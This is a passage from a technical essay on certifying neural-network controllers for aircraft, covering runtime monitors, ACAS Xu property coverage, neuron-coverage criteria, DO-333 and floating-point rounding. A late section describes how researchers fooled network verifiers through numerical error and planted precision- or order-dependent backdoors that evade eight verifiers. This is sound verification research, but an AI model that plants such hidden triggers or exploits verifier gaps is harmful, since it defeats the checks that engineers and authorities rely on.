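| Memory for the networks | 122 and 218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored entries | 162 and 39 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Where the guarantee applies | Continuous regions, at fixed speeds | Grid points | Grid points |

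The memory figures in the first column come from Christensen and colleagues' summary of the earlier work. The 122 MB figure is hard to explain, because even 45 networks of that shape would fit in less than 3 MB.

Christensen and colleagues point out that the network's quality affects only the size of the stored list. Even a very poor network would give the right advisory at every grid point once the list contained all its mistakes. They use this to address EASA's objectives on generalisation, since every grid point is tested.

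However, their guarantee holds only at the grid points, which are spaced 9 degrees apart in the other aircraft's bearing and, at long range, 8,000 feet apart in its distance. The original systems interpolate between table entries, while this one rounds. The turning system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues warn that a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points in each part, compared with 53,792 in theirs, so their memory figures do not predict the size of a real system.

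They compare their results with a table of at least 4 GiB, which makes the saving look larger than it is. A system that rounds to the nearest grid point needs only one advisory per point. At one byte each, the complete tables would take about 2.1 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the corresponding safety nets. The researchers estimate that more compact storage could shrink the second safety net to about 20 MiB, but the plain table could also be packed more tightly. At this scale, a developer would do better to leave out the network. The network might still save memory in the full system, but neither study shows this.

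Neither result proves that aircraft will avoid collisions, either. A safety net makes the network agree with the table, including any mistakes in it.

### Where the monitor runs out

The monitor must be able to measure the danger without relying on the network. This is possible for ground collision. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic system that takes control when impact is imminent, performs a set roll-and-pull manoeuvre, and returns control once the flight path is clear of terrain. The unverified controller here is the pilot, so the system shows that the architecture works but not that an authority would accept a network inside it. A monitor for the runway-sign classifier would be much harder to build, because no simple measurement reveals that the network has missed a sign.

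The backup must also work from every state in which it might take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to establish this: verify the backup thoroughly in advance, or assume nothing about it and check its behaviour during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

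For the tilting machine, a run-time check could combine the network's next command with a planned sequence of backup commands and predict the resulting tilt. If the tilt stays below 5 and ends near zero, the machine carries out the network's command. Otherwise it follows the last sequence that passed. The developer no longer has to prove the backup safe, but safety now depends on the checker, its model and its running time.

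The monitor must also be independent of the network. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple software. Running the two as separate programs is not enough if they share hardware or a sensor. If a shared tilt sensor stuck at zero, for example, the monitor would never intervene.

Even when these conditions are met, a cautious monitor reduces the network's benefit. With a one-command delay, the tilting machine's network controls only two-thirds of the recoverable range, and with a three-command delay only 16 percent. In ACAS Xu, about 95 percent of the table's advisories above 10,000 feet of separation are "clear of conflict", which a network can learn easily. Damour and colleagues found that agreement with the table was lower at short range and that the boxes needing exact solvers were mostly those where the table's advisory is an avoiding turn. Here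 too, the safety net may have to replace the network most often where its advice matters most.

These conditions suit some control functions much better than others:

| Function | Can the monitor measure the danger? | Is there a backup? | Suitable for a monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a drone inside a permitted area | Yes, from its position | End the flight before it reaches people | Yes |
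| Flying low over terrain | Yes, from position, speed and a terrain map | Roll and pull up | Yes |
| Running a cooling tower | Yes, from temperatures | A conventional controller or a safe shutdown | Yes, if the plant can tolerate either |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Yes, if their positions are reliable | A table or manoeuvre, if there is still time | Partly |
| Reading runway signs | Only with an airport map and an independent position | Stop the aircraft | Only with that second source |
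| Emergency landing by camera | Only with another accurate position source | Often none near the ground | Usually not |

In an ordinary landing guided by camera, a satellite position may be accurate enough to detect a large error in the network's position estimate while the aircraft is still high enough to abandon the approach. Close to the ground, the monitor needs a position nearly as accurate as the network's. If the aircraft has one, it could probably land without the network; otherwise, it still needs strong evidence about the network itself.

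## Whether the requirements can be complete, and what test coverage shows

Any evidence about a network depends on comparing its behaviour with something, and the five positions use different things. Learning assurance uses a data set and a performance threshold. Verification researchers use a list of properties, compiler developers use a source program, and designers of safety monitors need only the limits that the system must never cross. For ACAS Xu, engineers also have a reference table. Much of the disagreement about evidence comes from disagreement about how much of the intended behaviour people can write down.

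Agogino and colleagues call a formal specification complete if it states all the necessary and relevant behaviour. They also want it to be *realizable*, meaning that for any input, some output meets every requirement. Suppose the limiter must return z whenever z lies between −1 and 1, and must never change its command by more than 0.1 per cycle. No controller can meet both requirements if z jumps from 0 to 1. A tool can find this kind of conflict automatically, but not a missing requirement.

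### Four kinds of specification

Two faulty limiters show what each kind of specification leaves open. Both have a declared domain of −200 to 200. The *dead limiter* returns 0 for every z. The *spiked limiter* adds three neurons to the example controller:

u = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1 + 1,000·ReLU(z − 50) − 2,000·ReLU(z − 50.001) + 1,000·ReLU(z − 50.002)

The added terms cancel out except between 50 and 50.002, where the command climbs to 2 and drops back to 1.

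| Specification | What it leaves open | Dead limiter | Spiked limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference table with an entry every 0.1 | Behaviour between the entries | Found | Missed |
| The property "u stays between −1 and 1" | Which command to give within that range | Missed | Found by a verifier |
| The three-branch program | Whether the program is what the aircraft needs | Found | Found by an equivalence check |
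| 10,000 random examples and a threshold | Inputs without examples, and errors below the threshold | Found | Almost certainly missed |

If the examples are spread evenly over the domain, the chance that any of them lands on the spike is only about 5 percent. Even if one does, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would be acceptable under most thresholds.

The program does best here, but only because the limiter is simple enough to be described by a formula. Nobody can write a formula for what a runway sign looks like in pixels. Agogino and colleagues describe training data as instances of the requirements, since each example gives the right output for one input. For perception, these examples may be the only detailed specification available, and the training algorithm determines the output for every other input.

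In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues report that a network can sometimes outperform the ACAS Xu table because the network's output is continuous. When the two disagree, an engineer therefore has to decide which one is wrong rather than assume the table is right.

### How much ten properties cover

Katz and colleagues give exact input ranges for their ten ACAS Xu properties, so we can calculate how much of the function those properties describe. Each network accepts distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The shares below are fractions of the combined input space of all 45 networks.

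| Properties | What they require | Share of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A limit on how badly "clear of conflict" may score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 0.02% |
| 3 and 4 | No "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and straight ahead | Less than 0.00001% |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | One particular advisory | 0.0012% |
| 7 | No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 2.2% |
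| 8 | Either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0.0024% |

Property 7 accounts for nearly all of the total, because it covers the whole input space of one network. The other nine cover about 0.02 percent. Only four properties specify which advisory the network should give, and together they apply to about one part in 85,000.

Volume is a crude measure because real encounters are not spread evenly over these ranges. A short list could cover the dangerous ones, but this one does not. Properties 3 and 4 apply only when the pilot's own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, while every level-flight collision in Bak and Tran's simulations happened at less than half that speed. Property 5 covers aircraft 250 to 400 feet apart, which Bak and Tran would already count as a collision.

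Some of the properties may also be wrong. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Many of the 47 counterexamples in the 2026 verification competition may be harmless too, because the competition uses the same property. The counterexample to Property 8, where the network disagreed with the lookup table, was a real fault, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. In both cases the engineers needed knowledge beyond the list of properties to interpret the result.

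A developer could keep adding properties until they specified the permitted advisories for every situation. Damour and colleagues did almost exactly this for one pair of speeds. But a complete list of properties would amount to the table that the networks were meant to replace.

### Covering the code

Structural coverage of a neural network's code shows almost nothing about gaps in the requirements. A programmer would normally write ReLU once, as a shared function: *if t > 0, return t; otherwise return 0*. The example controller calls this function twice. When z = 0, the first call receives 1 and the second receives −1, so a single test runs both branches. Because the decision contains only one condition, this test achieves full MC/DC as well as full decision coverage.

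The slightly wrong limiter, with its weight of 0.99, also returns exactly 0 for z = 0. It therefore passes a test suite that meets the Level A coverage criterion, although its command reaches twice the limit at z = 101. Larger networks are no harder to cover. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an earlier finding that one randomly picked input covered all of a network's code. The paper concludes that developers can meet DO-178C's coverage objectives for a network, but that doing so shows little about the network, because the weights determine its behaviour and the control flow is trivial.

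### Covering the neurons

Researchers have tried to fix this by measuring coverage of neurons. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen later variants.

With a threshold of zero, the test z = 2 covers both neurons of the slightly wrong limiter. The output is 1.01, which a tolerance might allow. A stricter variant, *neuron boundary coverage*, requires a test that pushes each neuron beyond its highest value in the training data. If those data end at z = 3, a test at z = 3.1 is enough, and its output is still only 1.021.

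Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage falls from 67 percent at a threshold of 0 to 17 percent at 0.75.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, stayed closer to aviation practice and adapted MC/DC. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons feeding it as its conditions. Their main criterion, *sign-sign coverage*, requires two tests for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Between the two tests:

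- the earlier neuron must switch on or off,
- every other neuron in its layer must keep its state, and
- the later neuron must switch too.

Three other criteria replace one or both of these switches with a change in value. Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, so sign-sign coverage is a stricter standard.

It can still miss a large error. The limiter compiled from minimum and maximum, u = ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − z)) − 1, has one neuron in each of two layers, so there is a single pair to cover. The tests z = −2 and z = 2 cover it. Now suppose that training produced this instead:

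u = ReLU(2 − 0.7·ReLU(1 − z)) − 1

Both tests still cover the pair, and both outputs are exactly right. But the command is 0.3 instead of 0 at z = 0, and −0.4 instead of −1 at z = −1. Neither test falls in the range where the limiter has to pass its input through.

### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

Most experiments define a fault as an *adversarial example*, a slightly changed input for which the right answer stays the same but the network's answer changes. Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten networks that read handwritten digits. They reached at least 86.7 percent sign-sign coverage on each, and between 5.8 and 18.9 percent of the test pairs were adversarial examples.

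These figures don't show that coverage found the faults, because the method searched for the smallest change that would cover each pair, and searching for small changes is already a good way to find adversarial examples. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes this criticism of the field in general, attributing the reported successes to the adversarial search rather than to high coverage.

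Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link more directly. They modified two standard attack methods by adding a term that spreads activity across more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, including two that steer a car from camera images. They calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the number of faults found. Only two were both strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless.

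Newer criteria have not solved the problem. NLC, a leading measure published in 2023, replaces thresholds with the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that its value can fall when testers add tests. Two tests that give a neuron the values 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's developers proposed ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 percent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so it gives developers no point at which to stop testing, which an authority needs from a coverage criterion.

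The most recent study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), examined language models, so its results may not carry over to controllers. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. But coverage rose with test diversity, as expected, in 26 of 33 configurations for one measure of diversity and 30 of 33 for another.

Harel-Canada and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether code coverage, like neuron coverage, predicts how many faults a test suite finds. But DO-178C uses code coverage mainly to make engineers ask which requirement an untested line serves, and nobody can answer that question for a trained neuron that the tests fail to activate.

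The example controller, by contrast, is a compiled network, so if no test activates its second neuron, the engineer can see that the tests never went above z = 1, where the program has a boundary. Neuron coverage might therefore be useful for compiled networks, although they need it least.

### Covering the domain and the requirements

Testers can also ignore the network's structure and measure how well the tests cover its inputs. If they divide the limiter's domain into 40 cells of width 10 and put a test in the middle of each, the slightly wrong limiter fails badly, with a command of 2.04 at z = 105. This simple method finds an error that the structural measures above can miss, but only if somebody has declared the right domain and knows the right output in each cell.

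Image inputs have too many dimensions to divide up this way. Kim and colleagues describe *input domain coverage*, which uses a second network to compress each input into a few features and then counts the combinations of features that the tests include. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. This is more encouraging than most results for neuron coverage, though the features come from another trained network, which may have missed the same unusual conditions.

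Agogino and colleagues also describe a metric called FLIP, which applies the idea behind MC/DC to requirements. For each elementary constraint in a formal requirement, at least one test must show that the constraint helps satisfy the requirement. Developers can apply the same check to training data and generate examples for any constraint the data don't cover. However, the metric can't detect missing requirements.

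Neither the domain cells nor FLIP would require a test that reveals the spike in the limiter, because tests on either side of the spike satisfy both. A criterion that required a test for every activation pattern would reveal it, since the three extra neurons switch on one after another between 50 and 50.002. However, Sun and colleagues regard a closely related criterion as computationally intractable for large networks. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue that testing gives more assurance when it combines implementation-dependent and implementation-independent measures, and the spiked limiter supports their argument.

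### What DO-333 asks for instead

A developer who uses proof under DO-333 can replace structural coverage with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot call cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous. How well the developer can carry them out for a neural controller depends on where the controller came from.

| Activity | Trained network | Compiled network | Network with an extracted program |
|---|---|---|---|
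| Cover: prove every requirement and justify the assumptions | Yes, if the verifier finishes | Yes, by checking each branch | Yes, if someone proves that the two agree |
| Complete: specify an output for every input | Only with a full table or program | Yes | Yes, but the program needs independent requirements |
| Dataflow: show that no output depends on an input it should ignore | Difficult | Yes, by comparing the weights with the program | Only within the tolerance of the proof |
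| Extraneous: find code that serves no requirement | No accepted method | Yes, because every neuron has a source | Not for the network itself |

Completeness is the hardest condition for a trained network to meet. Moy and Ledinot explain that a developer can meet part of it by showing that the cases in the requirements don't overlap and together cover every input. The limiter's three branches pass this check if each boundary value is assigned to only one branch, but the ten ACAS Xu properties fail it.

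The data-flow condition is hard to verify for a neural network. In ordinary code, an analysis tool can trace which variables affect which outputs. In a fully connected network, every input feeds every neuron in the first layer, so the tool would report that every output depends on every input. The developer would instead have to prove that changing the forbidden input hardly changes the output, whatever the values of the other inputs. This requires analysing two copies of the network side by side, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small networks. It is usually better to remove the input before training.

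DO-333 leaves the search for extraneous code to human review because no practical formal tool can find all of it. At Airbus, reviewers only have to look for unreachable code, since the proofs cover everything that can run. A network has hardly any unreachable code because every neuron takes part in every calculation. The danger is unintended behaviour such as the spike, which a reviewer cannot recognise from trained weights. In a compiled limiter, a reviewer could identify the three extra neurons because they correspond to no line of the program.

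An extracted program that replaces the network can meet all four conditions, as other source code can. If the aircraft still runs the network, differences between the network and the program that are smaller than the equivalence proof's tolerance can go undetected.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

NASA researchers, working with the FAA and industry, have developed a more general way to frame the question. Their *Overarching Properties* replace a list of development tasks with three statements that the applicant has to justify:

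- *Intent*: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the system.
- *Correctness*: the implementation does what the defined behaviour says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

This suits neural controllers because it doesn't depend on low-level requirements. It also separates problems that coverage doesn't distinguish. The dead limiter is correct with respect to the property "u stays between −1 and 1", so the fault is in the intent, because the property leaves out most of what people want. If the requirements describe the limiter only for z between −3 and 3, the spike at z = 50 becomes a question of innocuity, and the developer must show that the spike can do no harm or that z never reaches 50.

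Innocuity also allows a short property list to serve as part of the evidence. The developer of a collision-avoidance network could prove the listed properties, then use a closed-loop proof or a safety monitor to show that the remaining behaviour is harmless. For the ACAS Xu networks, showing this would be most of the work, and the collisions that Bak and Tran found show that the remaining behaviour is not harmless without further protection.

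The main objection to the three Overarching Properties is that they specify what must be true but not how much evidence is enough. Under DO-178C, a developer knows when the objectives are met, and two authorities should reach similar decisions. An argument about innocuity depends much more on reviewers' judgement. Agogino and colleagues ask for a component that is correct against a validated intent and benign to the aircraft's safety, which is close to NASA's frame, but they also leave open what evidence would be sufficient at each level of criticality. Until authorities settle this, the Overarching Properties are more useful for organising an argument than for deciding whether to accept it.

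### Settling the question for one function

The dispute is often easier to settle for a particular controller than in general. The team can first ask whether anyone can state the right output for every input without consulting the network. This is possible for a limiter, a gain schedule or a complete advisory table. In these cases, the developer should prove that the network agrees with that specification, and neuron coverage adds little.

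Where nobody can do this, the team may still be able to define the harm in physical quantities, such as a tilt beyond 5 degrees or two aircraft within 500 feet. A proof about the closed loop or a monitor can then establish safety, while tests show whether the controller performs well. An incomplete specification is acceptable here because the missing part concerns performance.

For some functions, such as reading a runway sign, a developer can neither write a complete specification nor measure the danger without a second source of information. The developer then has only the data and can claim only the failure rate that the data support.

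An experiment can test whether a coverage measure is useful. A developer could plant known faults in copies of the controller, including narrow spikes, wrong slopes beyond the training data and dependence on a forbidden input. The developer would then run two test suites of the same size on these copies, one that meets the coverage criterion and one chosen at random. If the first suite doesn't find more of the planted faults, an authority has no reason to give credit for the coverage.

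## Whether the evidence survives finite-precision arithmetic

Even when the requirements are complete and a verifier has proved them all, the proof usually describes a network that calculates with real numbers. A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of most operations, so the network on the aircraft is a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The dispute is over whether ordinary testing can cover that difference or whether it needs its own proof.

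### A proved limiter that fails in 16 bits

Computers usually store real numbers in *floating point*, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of significant bits. The 16-bit format has 11 significant bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2,048, only even numbers from there to 4,096, and only multiples of four from there to 8,192. When a result falls between two representable numbers, the processor rounds it to the nearer one or, if they are equally near, to the one whose last significant bit is 0.

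Suppose the example controller, u = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1, receives z from a 12-bit sensor, whose readings are whole numbers from 0 to 4,095. At the full-scale reading, the calculation goes like this:

1. The reading 4,095 lies halfway between 4,094 and 4,096, and the computer stores 4,096.
2. The first neuron adds 1 to get 4,097, which rounds to 4,096.
3. The second neuron subtracts 1 to get 4,095, which also rounds to 4,096.
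4. The command is 4,096 − 4,096 − 1 = −1.

The correct command is +1, so the actuator moves fully in the wrong direction. Other readings give other errors:

| Reading | Stored as | First neuron | Second neuron | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,047 | 2,047 | 2,048 | 2,046 | 1 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0 |
| 2,050 | 2,050 | 2,052 | 2,048 | 3 |
| 4,095 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | −1 |

The proof that this network equals the limiter for every real z is correct. In finite-precision arithmetic, however, every reading above 2,047 produces a wrong command, and a quarter of those readings produce 3, which is three times the limit.

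A standard bound explains where the error comes from. *TAO* (2025) derives it for a sum of n numbers that a computer adds one after another:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)r / (1 − (n − 1)r) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

Here r is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit floating point and 2⁻¹¹ for 16-bit, and the bound requires (n − 1)r to be less than 1. The error depends on the size of the numbers added, even if they nearly cancel. The limiter subtracts one number near 4,096 from another to get an answer near 1, so a small relative error in either number can change the result by as much as the answer itself. For 51 numbers with magnitudes up to 10, roughly what one neuron in an ACAS Xu network might add, the error bound is 0.0015 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 13 in 16-bit.

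An added requirement can remove the fault in the limiter. One option is to require that z be a whole number no greater than 2,047. The upper limit alone is not enough, because a reading of 1,023.5 would still give a command of 0.5. The other option is to specify the accumulator width, the precision in which the computer holds intermediate results. With 32-bit intermediate results, the neurons return exactly 4,097 and 4,095, and the command is +1 again, even though the computer still stores the reading as 4,096.

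A developer could also switch to the version compiled from minimum and maximum, u = ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − z)) − 1, which gives +1 at full scale in 16-bit arithmetic. It never subtracts two large numbers, and its command stays between −1 and 1 however the processor rounds. Two networks that compute the same function in real arithmetic can therefore need different evidence.

### What the model description has to fix

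Programmers build the embedded network from the *ML Model Description*, which records every operation, the flow of data between operations and the final weights. It leaves out details that matter only for training. Any ambiguity in the description may lead to a fault in the embedded network.

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives an example from max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window. If the windows don't fit the image, the software pads the edges. Of the two training frameworks compared, Keras pads only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch pads both sides equally. For the row 1, 5, 2 and windows two values wide, Keras forms the windows (1, 5) and (2, padding) and returns 5, 2. PyTorch, with a padding of one, forms (padding, 1) and (5, 2) and returns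 1, 5. The description "max-pooling with padding" would allow both results.

The developer must then show *semantics preservation*, that is, that the network on the target still behaves as the verified one did. Gauffriau and colleagues read the draft industry standard as requiring the target to reproduce the trained model's execution exactly. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) consider that exact reproduction would take a great deal of work, because the developer would have to reverse-engineer a training framework that changes regularly. They define semantics as preserved if the target version implements the description and still meets every performance threshold that the trained network met.

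They distinguish four levels of detail, and each level includes the ones before it. The last column applies them to the example controller.

| Level | What the description fixes | What follows for a reading of 4,095 |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical functions, over real numbers | The command is +1 |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range | With 16-bit results, it is −1 or 0, depending on the order of operations |
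| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential | It is −1 if the final 1 comes off last and every result is 16-bit |
| SL3 | Where the processor holds each value, which arithmetic units it uses, and how it rounds | The exact bits of the command |

The order matters because 4,096 − (4,096 + 1) is 0 in this format, while (4,096 − 4,096) − 1 is −1. SL3 matters because some processors hold intermediate results in registers with extra precision. If the compiler runs out of registers and moves a value to memory, the processor rounds it. Recompiling the same source code could then change the limiter's command from +1 to −1.

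Existing file formats don't reach these levels. Valot and colleagues use ONNX, which most training frameworks can export, but they find that it omits important details of some operations and doesn't define what happens when a number goes out of range. Gauffriau and colleagues preferred the NNEF format for its more formal specification, but had to add a definition of how a series of instructions executes. A working group is preparing a safety profile of ONNX to fill such gaps.

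### An error budget

Valot and colleagues connect the rounding error to the performance thresholds through a budget. The largest error over the test set is the simplest measure to work through. Let f(x) be the right answer for input x, f₁(x) the trained network's answer and f₂(x) the target's answer, and let R be the largest error that the designer accepts. For every test input,

|f(x) − f₂(x)| = |f(x) − f₁(x) + f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

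The largest error on the target is therefore no more than the trained network's largest error plus the largest difference between the two versions. The target meets the threshold if that difference is at most

ε = R − max |f(x) − f₁(x)|

The team tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from 20 measurements over 16 time steps. The designer allowed a maximum error of 1.0, and the trained network's was 0.55, which left about 0.45 for error added by the implementation. The other performance measures have similar formulas, and the strictest left only 0.008. Once the designer has set ε, the engineers who build the embedded version only have to compare its outputs with the trained network's and don't need the correct answers.

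A second network estimates the loads on a helicopter, with an allowance of 0.015. Valot and colleagues ran both in several formats, including 32-bit code generated for an embedded PowerPC processor:

| Number format | Weight network, allowance 0.008 | Loads network, allowance 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
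| 16-bit floating point with 8 significant bits | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The second and third columns show the largest differences the team observed. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding uses less than a ten-thousandth of either allowance, which suggests it is harmless for many ordinary controllers. The shorter formats leave a much smaller margin. The paper marks the two results of 0.01 as failures, although the printed values are below the limit.

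Like the rest of the evidence in learning assurance, these figures are measurements, taken on 4,288 and 2,000 test inputs. If the limiter's test set ended at a reading of 2,047, the measured difference would be zero, even though the command would be 3 three readings higher. Valot and colleagues say future work might prove the bound instead. They also note that EASA's concept paper limits this verification to the test set, which may not be sufficient.

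### Attacks on verified networks

The gap between the proved network and the running one is wide enough for researchers to exploit deliberately. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, without altering the trained networks. They worked in three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that small changes won't alter its classification.
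2. Ask the verifier for the permitted change that comes closest to altering the classification.
3. Add random changes of about one part in five million until the running network gets the answer wrong.

One study tested 32 images from each of two data sets on five implementations of the same calculation, and found a counterexample to the verifier's claim in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method, accounted for 32 of the failures, while two other implementations accounted for 8 and 9. The images were deliberately borderline, so the results don't show that a typical verified image is at risk. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) went further and found such counterexamples for unaltered test images.

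Jia and Rinard reject the fix of proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the verifier's own error is smaller than that margin. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues published an attack using networks built to cause numerical errors in the verifier's solver, so that it "proves" something false even about the real-valued network.

A verifier that rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up correctly encloses the network's real-valued output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this theoretical soundness. They show that it doesn't imply practical soundness, which requires the bounds to enclose the output that the deployed network computes.

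Their proof relies on sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, this sum is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the 1 is lost to rounding. The same cancellation defeats the limiter. Szász and colleagues used it to build a neuron that detects the computer's precision, which they connected to a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic.

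Other detectors respond to the order of addition. In a 32-bit floating-point sum, 512 ones count toward the total if they come before 2²⁴, but if 2²⁴ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding. On graphics processors, the order depends on the workload. On one of them, a backdoored network got 0.11 percent of the images right when it processed them one at a time, and 98.11 percent when it processed ten at a time.

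Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including close relatives of the tool that leads VNN-COMP. All eight missed the precision-dependent backdoor and the hardest order-dependent one, but they found the easiest order-dependent one because their bounds happened to cover it. The hardest order-dependent backdoor never activated in any computing environment the team tried. The team argues that a sound verifier should still find it, since users can seldom list every order of operations their software might choose.

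Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds enclose the deployed output when the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. An aircraft computer running one fixed sequence of instructions can meet that condition much more easily than a graphics processor in a data centre. For certification, this proof is more useful than results about backdoors, because honest developers don't plant them and a reviewer might notice a weight of 16,777,216.

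### Verifying the C code

A developer can also skip the real-valued model and verify the program that will run. General software verifiers, which search C programs for violated assertions, already account for floating-point rounding. They can find faults like the one in SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|) never decreases as x increases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 by about 0.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

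In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight such verifiers on 912 small programs, from single functions to whole networks. They knew in advance which programs met their specifications, in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Verifier | Correct answers | False alarms | False proofs |
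|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a tool judged 11 percent of the programs correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. As with network verifiers, false proofs are more serious than false alarms, and PeSCo gave ten false proofs.

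The tools also scale poorly. They solved 42 percent of the problems about single layers with two to ten inputs. On 296 problems about small control networks, for tasks such as spacecraft docking and formation flight, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Those networks have two layers of 64 to 256 neurons, a size that verifiers for real-valued networks handle routinely. For now, a developer can usually get a proof only about the real-valued network, not about the finite-precision implementation that actually runs.

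Progress has been uneven. The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, gave hundreds of wrong answers because of a bug that nobody noticed until an earlier edition of these tests. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114. A developer who wanted to qualify such a tool would have to choose one version and test it thoroughly.

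One finding suggests that rounding seldom matters. To create the control problems and a related group, Manino and colleagues translated networks from VNN-COMP into C and replayed the known counterexamples there. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of 208 false properties. This is weaker evidence about properties that hold with only a tiny margin, where rounding is most likely to change the answer.

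For a controller with one 12-bit input, the simplest remedy is to test all 4,096 possible readings on the target computer. This is a complete proof for the deployed program, provided each command depends only on the current reading and the program always executes the same way. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. Five 12-bit inputs have about 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take more than 36,000 years to test at a million per second.

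### Integers and fixed-point numbers

Calculating with integers avoids much of this trouble. Integer addition is exact and gives the same result in any order, as long as no result is out of range. *Fixed-point* arithmetic extends this to fractions by treating some of an integer's bits as lying after the binary point. Multiplication still needs rounding, but with k fractional bits, dropping the extra bits causes an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ, whatever the size of the result.

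The example controller is exact for every 12-bit reading when it uses 16-bit signed integers, although 16-bit floating point fails for half of them. However, integer arithmetic introduces a risk of overflow. If the programmer uses three of the 16 bits for fractions to get finer commands, the largest number that fits is 4,095.875. At full scale, the first neuron should return 4,096, which is too large. On many processors the result wraps around to −4,096, the ReLU turns that into 0, and the command becomes 0 − 4,094 − 1 = −4,095. Using two fractional bits instead raises the limit to 8,191.75, and the command is correct again. The model description must therefore specify what happens when a number is out of range, and the developer must prove either that this never happens or that the result is safe.

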